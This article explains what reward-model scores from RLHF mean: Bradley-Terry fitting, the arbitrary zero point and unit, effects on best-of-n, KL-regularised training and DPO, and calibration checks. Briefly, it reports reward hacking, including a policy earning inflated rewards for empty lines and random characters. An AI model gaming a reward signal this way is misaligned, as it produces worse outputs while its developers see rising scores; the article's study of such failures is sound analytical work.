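# Scalar reward values as a measure of alignment: what the numbers from a reward model can and cannot mean

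## How a reward model turns comparisons into a score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a language model's answer to a prompt a single number, the reward score, which should be higher the more people would favour the answer. Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on human judgements when nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the training that developers do after a language model has learned to predict text, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Because the reward score stands in for human approval, people often read it as a measure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour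 fits what people want from it.

What a reward score of 3.2 can mean depends on how the score came about. It looks like a grade for the answer, but no person ever gave a grade.

### The training pipeline

The standard recipe has three steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. They first hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts gave the team a large set of comparisons, to which they fitted a reward model. In the last step, the fine-tuned language model, now called the "policy", wrote answers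 to 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step needed no human labelling, because a trained reward model can score as many answers as the developers like. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already applied the same recipe to summaries of Reddit posts.

The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model's last layer gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Developers replace that layer with one that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this design, trained on pairs of answers, as standard.

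Raters compare answers instead of grading them because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two answers is better. But each comparison carries little information. In Zhao's example, a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The label records the choice but not how much the rater cared about caution or brevity, so the reward model has to infer that from many other comparisons. The judgements are also not ground truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people make them under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

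*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had 1,819 people compare explanations of whether a human or an AI had written a text, fitted reward models to the 18,891 comparisons and trained a policy on the scores. In 550 trials with 85 participants, people preferred the trained policy's explanation to one from an unoptimised model 62.2% of the time. But the trained policy often pointed to signs of human authorship in texts that an AI had written.

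### From comparisons to a number

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $r(x,y)$ is the reward score of answer $y$, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a person prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The score gap is $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to 1.

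*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains this curve with a simple account of how people choose. Each answer has a hidden value to the person judging it. Random noise disturbs both values at the moment of judging, and the person picks the answer whose noisy value is higher. If the noise follows the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic in the difference between the hidden values. Whether people really choose this way is an empirical question, and the assumption is useful mainly because it makes fitting easy.

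To fit the scores, developers minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of human comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ is the answer the person rejected, $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the comparisons. Minimising this quantity means finding the scores under which the choices people actually made were most probable. It is ordinary logistic regression, applied to score gaps.

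Take three answers A, B and C to one prompt, with reward scores 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5.

| Pair | Score gap | Probability of preferring the first | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| B over C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 4.5 to 1 |
| A over C | 2.5 | 0.92 | 12.2 to 1 |

The comparison adds 0.31 to the loss before averaging if the labeller picks A, and 1.31 if the labeller picks B. Training then raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the other. The change is larger when the choice was less probable under the current scores, and very small when the scores already predicted the choice with confidence.

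The first two probabilities in the table determine the one in the last row, because odds multiply under the Bradley-Terry model (2.72 times 4.48 is 12.2). Suppose a group of people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 82%, but A over C only 60%. No three scores can reproduce those choices, so the fitted scores will be a compromise that is wrong about every pair.

If the earlier answer that scored 3.2 is compared with an answer to the same prompt that scored 1.2, the gap is 2.0 and the model predicts that people will prefer the first answer 88% of the time. If the other answer scored 4.2, the prediction drops to 27%. Without a second score, there is no prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns practitioners that a single reward score has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning. The zero point is also a convention, which Ouyang and colleagues set by shifting all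 scores until the contractors' example answers averaged 0.

The usual check on a reward model is within-prompt accuracy, the share of answer pairs for the same prompt that the model orders as the human labels do. Ouyang and colleagues found an accuracy of 72.4% for labellers whose comparisons were used in training and 69.6% for labellers whose comparisons were not. Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have. Accuracy measures only whether the two scores are in the right order, so a pair with a gap of 0.01 counts the same as a pair with a gap of 5.

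Some reward models learn from pointwise ratings, which are grades that people give to single answers. One example is NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, which scores five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, from 0 to 4. Developers can also prompt a general language model to judge an answer and give a score. For example, *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses a prompt with instructions to justify the assessment briefly and then give a number from 1 to 10.

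### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. Places in a race form an ordinal scale. They give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so any other numbers in the same order would work as well. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting to Fahrenheit, loses no information. Kilograms form a ratio scale. Zero means no mass, 20 kilograms is twice 10, and only a change of unit preserves all this information.

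Stevens concluded from this that one should use only statistics that stay the same whichever legitimate version of the scale one picks, a rule restated in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996). Statisticians have disputed it ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that current uses of the scheme ignore both the early criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results. For reward scores, a weaker version of the rule is enough, and it is hard to dispute. If two sets of scores explain every human comparison equally well but lead a developer to different decisions, then the comparisons did not settle the decision.

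### What developers do with the scores

The least demanding use of reward scores is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores within one prompt matters, so an ordinal scale is sufficient. If three answers score 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5, raising the second score to 1.9 doesn't change which answer the developer keeps.

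Training a policy takes more. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that starting model. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Zhao derives the ideal solution: the policy should produce each answer with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. So the sizes of the gaps count. If the starting model could produce only A, B and C, with equal probability, and $\beta$ is 1, the trained policy would give A 69% of the time, B 25% and C 6%. With B's score raised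 to 1.9 the order is the same, yet the shares become 50%, 46% and 4%. Policy training treats the scores for one prompt as an interval scale.

A developer filtering training data may pool answers to many prompts and keep the top 30% by reward score. Only the order of the scores matters here too, but it now includes the order of answers to different prompts, which the labellers never judged. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows why getting this order right is a separate requirement. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt, a prompt offset, does not change any comparison within that prompt or any best-of-n choice, but it can move all of that prompt's answers into or out of the selected set. NVIDIA states in its model card for *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* that a higher score means higher quality only for answers to the same prompt.

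Accepting or rejecting single answers also requires a fixed point on the scale that means the same thing for every prompt. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, lets users set such a threshold and uses 0.7 in its example. A pair of answers passes only if the better one scores above the threshold and the worse one below it. *RubricHub* (2026) discards all answers under a threshold and keeps the best of the rest. Both use scores with a built-in frame of reference. *CuratorKIT* uses an AI judge's grades, and *RubricHub* uses the share of a checklist's points that an answer earns. A Bradley-Terry score has no built-in frame of reference, so a developer who wants to use it to accept or reject answers has to add a calibration step that ties scores to some observed outcome.

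Developers average reward scores over many prompts and treat the average as a result. Ouyang and colleagues used reward scores to choose among versions of their fine-tuned model, and also to choose the text placed before GPT-3's prompts. Averaging assumes that a one-point difference means the same amount anywhere on the scale, so it requires at least an interval scale. Comparing two models is safer if both answer the same prompts, because any prompt offsets then cancel in the difference. Percentage changes require a ratio scale. A rise in average reward from 0.5 to 1.0 looks like a doubling, but the scores would fit the human comparisons equally well if 10 were added to each of them, and the same rise would then be about 5%.

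Mean reward can also rise without the outputs getting better. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) plots mean reward over 20 rounds of training, with the scores rescaled to start at mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The paper uses this rescaling because the policy in earlier runs received inflated rewards for writing empty lines and random characters.

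## Why the zero point and the unit are arbitrary

The three answers in the earlier example score 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5. They could just as well score 12.0, 11.0 and 9.5, because adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predicted probability of any human comparison, or the training loss. Doubling the scores does change the predicted probabilities. But the spread of the scores also depends on things that have little to do with the answers, such as how consistent the labellers were and how long the developers trained the reward model.

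### Adding a constant to every score for a prompt

Let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt, and define new scores $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For any two answers to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The Bradley-Terry probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to both scores changes neither. Adding 10 to all three scores in the example leaves the gaps at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5 and the probabilities at 0.73, 0.82 and 0.92. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 10 to all scores for a question about tax law and subtracting 40 from all scores for a request for a poem would not change the loss.

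Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two reward functions give the same probability for every pair of answers to a prompt, they also give the same score gaps, because the logistic function is strictly increasing. Their scores can therefore differ only by a constant added to the score of every answer to that prompt. A full set of choice probabilities determines the scores for a prompt up to this constant, but real datasets may lack some of the comparisons needed to do so. If labellers compared A with B and C with D but never compared A or B with C or D, the scores of C and D could move up or down together without affecting the fit.

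A trained reward model's scores still include some offset for each prompt. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee et al., 2025) describes a reward model as a single network that stands in for many Bradley-Terry models, one per prompt. The offsets depend on the weights that all prompts share, the initial values of those weights and how the network generalises. The labels don't directly constrain the offsets.

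The arbitrary zero point causes trouble when someone combines several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that if each model has its own offsets, taking the median or the minimum of their scores is meaningless. Suppose one model scores answers A and B at 2 and 1, a second scores them at 12 and 11, and a third at −5.5 and −5. A cautious developer who takes the lowest score for each answer gets −5.5 for A and −5 for B, and picks B. Now add 20 to both of the third model's scores, which changes none of its predictions. The minimum becomes 2 for A and 1 for B, and the developer picks A. Averaging the models' scores avoids this problem because the offsets cancel when one answer's average is subtracted from the other's.

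### How noise sets the unit

Solving the Bradley-Terry equation for the score gap gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)},$$

so a score gap is a difference in log-odds. Each extra point multiplies the odds by 2.72. For predicting choices this is a perfectly definite unit. It isn't a definite amount of quality, and the account of hidden values and random noise shows why.

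Write $u(x,y)$ for an answer's hidden value and $b$ for the scale of the Gumbel noise. The difference between two independent draws of this noise follows a logistic distribution with the same scale, so the probability of preferring $y_1$ is $\sigma\big((u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2))/b\big)$. Setting this equal to the Bradley-Terry probability gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \frac{u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2)}{b}.$$

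The score gap is the gap in hidden value divided by the noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the same formula for players in a game and note that the noise constant can simply be absorbed into the values. For two answers whose hidden values differ by 2, the result is:

| Noise scale | Probability of preferring the better answer | Score gap |
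|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.5 |

The answers are the same in all three rows. Only the labellers differ.

"Noise" can come from disagreement between annotators as well as from carelessness. In Sun and colleagues' derivation for human labelling, each annotator judges a given pair in a fixed way, with a personal bias for or against each answer, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. A large $b$ then means that people disagree. So a small score gap can come from similar answers, careless labelling or a divided population, and we can't tell which from the choice frequencies alone.

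Sun and colleagues make the same point by calculating how often labellers favour the truly better of two answers to a prompt. They draw the answers at random and assume that the hidden values are normally distributed. The result depends only on the ratio of the spread of the values to the noise scale. If the two are equal, about 67.5% of labels are correct, and if the spread is twice the noise, about 77.8% are. Halving the noise therefore has the same effect on the data as doubling the differences between answers.

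The unit also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Normally distributed noise gives the older Thurstone model of 1927, in which the preference frequencies 0.73, 0.82 and 0.92 correspond to gaps of about 0.62, 0.91 and 1.43, measured in standard deviations of the noise difference. The first gap is 62% of its Bradley-Terry counterpart and the last is 57%, so no change of unit converts one set of gaps into the other. According to Sun and colleagues, the logistic curve prevailed because it fitted better in practice and was easier to work with.

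### When each pair has only one label

All of this assumes that the choice frequencies are known. If 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A, the best-fitting gap is finite because 27 people chose B. The average loss for this pair is lowest at a gap of 1.0, where it is 0.58. At a gap of 2.0 it is 0.67, because the 27 choices of B add much more to the loss.

Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, so the labels may not conflict. Suppose the only labels are A over B, B over C and A over C. With scores of 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5, the average loss is 0.198. Doubling the scores lowers it to 0.061, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.007. Whenever a set of scores puts every labelled pair in the right order, multiplying those scores by a number above 1 lowers the loss further, but never to zero, so no finite scores fit best.

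In practice, training stops before that, and the size of the gaps depends on the number of passes through the data, the learning rate and any penalty on large weights or scores. Conflicting labels on many similar pairs can also limit the gaps. If the model cannot tell the pairs apart, it has to treat their labels much like repeated labels for one pair. This effect is weaker when the model has more capacity to memorise single pairs, so a larger model trained on the same labels may well end up with larger gaps.

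Hong and colleagues looked for the source of this growth inside the network. The last layer multiplies the model's internal state at the end of the answer, the hidden state $h(x,y)$, by a weight vector $W$. The score is therefore

$$r(x,y) = \lVert W \rVert \cdot \lVert h(x,y) \rVert \cdot \cos\psi,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length (the norm) of a vector and $\psi$ is the angle between the two. Across four base models with four training runs each, the length of $W$ stayed close to 1, where it had started. The hidden states did change. Over one pass through the data, the average distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers increased steadily, and so did its variation from pair to pair. The paper argues that the resulting spread in hidden-state norms is the main reason why reward models do worse on unfamiliar data.

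The proposed remedy is a penalty on the average score in each training batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BSR}} = \left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\big[r(x_i,y_{i,w}) + r(x_i,y_{i,l})\big]\right)^2,$$

where $B$ is the batch and BSR stands for batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. The team trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons, with another reward model, ArmoRM, standing in for the true preferences. Models trained with the penalty had a much narrower spread of hidden-state norms, and they agreed best with ArmoRM in all four test settings, which included new prompts and answers from language models that had contributed nothing to the training data. A loss that pushed the gaps further apart did worse than the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Dividing out the magnitude of the scores altogether also did worse in every setting, so magnitude apparently carries some useful information.

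The gains on real preference data were mixed. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses an AI judge and corrects for length, a policy trained with a more weakly penalised reward model won 9.02% of comparisons, against 8.41% for the policy trained with the plain reward model. The first policy's answers were about 40% shorter.

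Hong and colleagues write that the penalty pushes each answer's score towards zero in proportion to its size, but the formula above doesn't do that. Its derivative with respect to any one score is the batch average divided by $|B|$, which is the same for every answer in the batch. A batch of two answers scored +100 and −100 incurs no penalty. A penalty on the sum of the squared scores would have the stated effect. The narrower spread is a measured result, but the formula explains only a shift in the zero point and doesn't directly explain why the gaps should shrink.

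### Which uses survive the ambiguity

There is a general way to decide whether such ambiguity matters. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function $f$, which takes the true reward function and returns the data it would generate. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ with $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ are indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. A use of the reward function is a second function $g$, which returns the result that the developer is after, such as a trained policy. The data suffice for the use if

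$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Every reward function that fits the data must lead to the same result. The developer doesn't need to know the true reward function, only which class it belongs to.

Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise narrow down the reward function more than comparisons without noise. Error-free judgements show only which option is better, but noisy ones also show how often people choose it, and the size of the reward gap can be calculated from that frequency. This requires unlimited data, so that every pair gets many labels, and noise with exactly the assumed form and a known scale. Skalse and colleagues state that many other kinds of noise lack this property, and that real human data are unlikely to match the assumptions perfectly.

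The relevant changes to reward scores are adding a prompt offset, doubling all scores, and stretching each prompt's scores unevenly while keeping their order.

| Use | Prompt offset | Doubling | Uneven stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | same choice | same choice | same choice |
| KL-regularised training | same policy | same as halving $\beta$ | different policy |
| Fixed threshold | different selection | different selection, unless the threshold is 0 | different selection |

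Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need not predict choice probabilities, because best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores. They trained ordinary classifiers to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, one answer at a time, and used the output as the score. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, two datasets and simulated labels, the classifiers did better overall and coped better with labelling errors, while Bradley-Terry models did better when the labels were of high quality. They go too far, however, in suggesting that a change of scale that keeps the order never affects the outcome of optimisation. Such a change doesn't affect which answer best-of-n picks, but it can change the result of KL-regularised training.

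Written out in full, the optimal policy for KL-regularised training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding $c(x)$ to the scores multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. Doubling the scores replaces $r/\beta$ by $2r/\beta$, which is the same as $r/(\beta/2)$. The policy is exactly the one that the original scores would have produced with half the penalty weight. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for policies whose probabilities are exponential in the reward, in settings with many successive decisions.

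In the example, with three equally likely answers at the start and $\beta = 1$, the effect is large:

| Scores | A | B | C | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 53% | 32% | 15% | 0.11 |
| Original | 69% | 25% | 6% | 0.33 |
| Doubled | 88% | 12% | 0.6% | 0.70 |

A developer would get the first row from labellers who are twice as noisy, and could get the last row by training the reward model for longer on single labels. So a value of $\beta$ has meaning only relative to the reward model it was used with. Two teams that both report $\beta = 0.05$ may have optimized their models against the reward to very different degrees, and a developer who swaps in a new reward model without adjusting $\beta$ has probably changed the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. The KL divergence reached is easier to compare, since it doesn't depend on the unit of the scores.

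Stretching the scores unevenly can also change which policy has the higher average. A policy that always gives answer B averages 1.0, and one that gives A or C with equal probability averages 0.75. If A's score were raised to 4.0, the order of the answers would stay the same, but the second policy would have the higher average, at 1.75. Purely ordinal data therefore don't determine which of the two policies has the higher average reward. Skalse and colleagues note that ordinal information is insufficient wherever outcomes are random. They also recommend preserving the whole ranking of policies, because practical training methods are not guaranteed to find the best one.

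### Rewards hidden in a policy

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the human comparisons themselves, and Zhao derives it from the optimal policy given above. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term, the implicit reward, measures how much more likely the trained policy is than the starting model to produce the answer. The second term is a prompt offset. It is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when answers to that prompt are compared. DPO can therefore put the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss without computing $Z(x)$, which would require a sum over all possible answers.

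The implicit reward is zero when an answer is exactly as likely as it was before training. The rule that probabilities add up to 1 determines where this zero falls. In the example, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 0.73, −0.27 and −1.77, with the same gaps as before, 1.0 and 1.5. B's score is negative because training moved probability from B to A, even though people prefer B to C 82% of the time. For every prompt, if one answer gains probability, another must lose some, so some implicit rewards will be negative even if all the answers are excellent. Adding 10 to every score in the reward function would have led to the same policy and hence the same implicit rewards, so the original offset can't be recovered from them. The unit is also arbitrary, because the log-ratio is multiplied by whatever $\beta$ the developer chose.

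### Conventions that set a zero

Developers often choose a zero point deliberately. The simplest way, described in Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a guide to its training software, is to subtract a reward model's average score from every score. This shifts the whole dataset by the same amount, so the differences between prompts don't change.

*Helping or Herding?* goes further and builds the centring into training. For each pair, it penalises

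$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2,$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one and $\eta$ is a small positive number. (The printed objective adds this term to a likelihood that is to be maximised. It has to be subtracted to work as a penalty.) For a single pair, the penalty is zero when the two scores are equally far above and below zero, whatever the gap between them, so it fixes the offset without disturbing the prediction. In the three-answer example, with all three pairs in the data and a very small $\eta$, the scores would settle near 1.17, 0.17 and −1.33, which average 0. The purpose was to make several reward models comparable enough for a median or minimum. Hugging Face offers the same penalty as an option, switched off by default, with a recommended weight of 0.01.

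Another reason for centring is to stabilise training across prompts. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) does this by adding a constant for each prompt that brings the mean reward close to zero. Documentation on Mintlify for the same Hugging Face trainer also recommends centring to reduce reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model. At least in the ideal case, moving the zero point can't itself reduce reward hacking, because the optimal policy is the same for every offset. If centring does reduce reward hacking, the benefit must come from how the penalty changes the network during training or from how a practical algorithm behaves with smaller numbers.

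A third convention ties the zero to reference answers, as OpenAI did when it shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged 0. An answer with a positive score on this scale can still score lower than the human answer to the same prompt, because only the average is set to 0. For example, if the human answers to two prompts score 5 and −5, an answer that scores 3 is worse than the human one for the first prompt and better for the second. Subtracting the reference answer's score separately for each prompt fixes this. A positive difference then means that the model predicts people will prefer the new answer to the reference more than half the time.

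Setting the zero point at a reference answer's score makes a positive score mean that the reward model rates an answer above the reference. This is useful, but the gap between the two original scores already gave the same information. Replacing a good reference with a poor one would raise every score without improving any answer. Centring the scores for each prompt on their mean has a similar problem, because the mean depends on which answers are in the sample. If they are all bad, the least bad one gets a positive score. No choice of zero can distinguish a prompt with three good answers from a prompt with three bad ones if the score gaps are the same, because the comparisons between the answers are the same too.

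Fixing the zero point requires another kind of data besides rankings. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together narrow down the reward function more than either does alone, if each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves open. Pointwise ratings are an obvious candidate for the second source, because a labeller who grades all three answers to a prompt as poor provides information that no ranking of those answers contains.

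### What comparisons do recover

The case for reward scores rests on the differences between scores, and a mathematical result supports relying on them. Sun and colleagues begin with a puzzle about the amount of data. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each on average, which is plenty to estimate one score per model. Reward modelling typically has one comparison for every two answers, far too few to estimate a separate score for each answer, and the reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared.

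It can work because the reward model predicts scores from features of the text. Sun and colleagues represent each prompt and answer by an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers computed by a language model, and fit a neural network that maps embeddings to scores. They prove that as the number of comparisons grows, the network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Over a large part of the embedding space, the differences between its scores also approach the true differences in reward, so the scores converge to the true reward up to an additive constant.

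The conditions are substantial:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with noise of one fixed scale.
- The true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, so the embedding has to capture everything that matters to the labellers.
- Few of the compared pairs have preference probabilities close to 0 or 1.
- The network has a suitable size and sparsity, and training comes close to the lowest possible loss.

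The number of arbitrary constants depends on which answers labellers compare. The paper's setup allows comparisons between answers to different prompts, in which case a single constant for the whole dataset may be all that remains undetermined. If labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, the theorem covers only differences in reward between those answers, and each prompt has its own arbitrary constant.

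The third condition matters because large gaps are hard to estimate. A small error in a probability $p$ is multiplied by about $1/(p(1-p))$ when it is converted to an error in the gap. Mistaking 0.50 for 0.51 changes the gap by 0.04, while mistaking 0.98 for 0.99 changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should involve answers of fairly similar quality. A reported gap of 1 therefore deserves more trust than a reported gap of 5.

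The theorem also gives little comfort about datasets of realistic size. Its error bound for the probabilities contains a term that shrinks with the number of comparisons $n$ as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)s}{(1+\alpha)s+d}},$$

where $s$ measures the smoothness of the true reward and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how rarely the probabilities come near 0 or 1. For an embedding with 2,000 dimensions, $s = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the exponent is about −0.001, so ten times as much data reduces this term by roughly 0.2%. The bound also contains logarithms of $n$, which grow faster than that over any practical range. This is a worst case over all functions of the given smoothness. Human preferences may depend on far fewer than 2,000 directions in the embedding, and a network could then learn them much faster than the bound suggests, but that has to be checked against held-out human choices.

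## Does a score gap predict how often people will prefer an answer?

A score gap of 1.0 predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. To test this, a developer can collect many pairs of answers with gaps near 1.0 and count how often people chose the higher-scoring one. If they did so in about 73% of cases, and the counts match the predictions at other gaps too, the reward model is calibrated.

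Within-prompt accuracy can't show whether a score gap predicts how often people will prefer an answer, because it ignores the size of the gap. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the same 99,926 pairs, using labels that expressed different degrees of confidence. Three of the models had average gaps 10%, 17% and 18% smaller than a model trained on ordinary labels, but their accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. The four models can hardly all be calibrated, even though they order answers about equally well.

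### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Write $\hat p$ for the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. A reward model is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid \hat p = p) = p.$$

Few pairs have the same predicted probability, so the developer groups similar predictions into bins. The table below shows 1,000 invented pairs grouped this way. Each prediction is the probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, so none is below 0.5.

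| Predicted probability | Pairs | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Difference | Difference × share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.013 |

A reliability diagram plots the third column on the horizontal axis and the fourth on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points lie below it, and the gap widens to the right, so the model is overconfident, especially where its predicted probabilities are highest. Points above the diagonal would mean the model was underconfident.

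The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed}_m - \text{predicted}_m\,\big|,$$

where $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. The last column adds up to 0.058, so the predictions are off by about 6 percentage points on average. All the errors go in the same direction in this example, so the ECE equals the average prediction (71.1%) minus the accuracy (65.3%).

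Preference datasets usually list the preferred answer first. If the developer kept that order, the first answer would win every comparison and the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by entering each pair twice, in both orders and with opposite labels. This makes the diagram symmetric, so if a prediction of 0.85 has an observed frequency of 0.75, a prediction of 0.15 has a frequency of 0.25. Putting the answer the model scores higher first, as in the table, gives the same ECE if the bins are symmetric around 0.5.

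A low ECE doesn't make a reward model useful. A model that gives every answer the same score predicts 0.5 for every pair, and it is perfectly calibrated if each pair appears in the data in both orders. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If people choose the higher-scoring answer 95% of the time for half the pairs in a bin and 55% for the other half, a model that predicts 0.75 for all of them shows no error in that bin. With the bin sizes and predictions in the table, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance.

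### One label or a share of people

Many benchmarks give each pair of answers a single label for which one counts as better. With these labels, the observed frequency in a bin is how often the model agrees with the benchmark, and the ECE measures how well the model's confidence matches that frequency. The frequency may differ from the share of people who would prefer the answer.

Suppose a reward model predicts a 75% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 100 pairs. In one dataset, everyone prefers the higher-scoring answer in 75 pairs and the other answer in the remaining 25. In a second dataset, 75% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer in every pair. With one label per pair, the higher-scoring answer is preferred about 75% of the time in both datasets, so the model looks calibrated on both. But it predicts the division of opinion correctly only in the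 second dataset. It is wrong about every pair in the first, where the share of people who prefer the higher-scoring answer is always either 100% or 0%.

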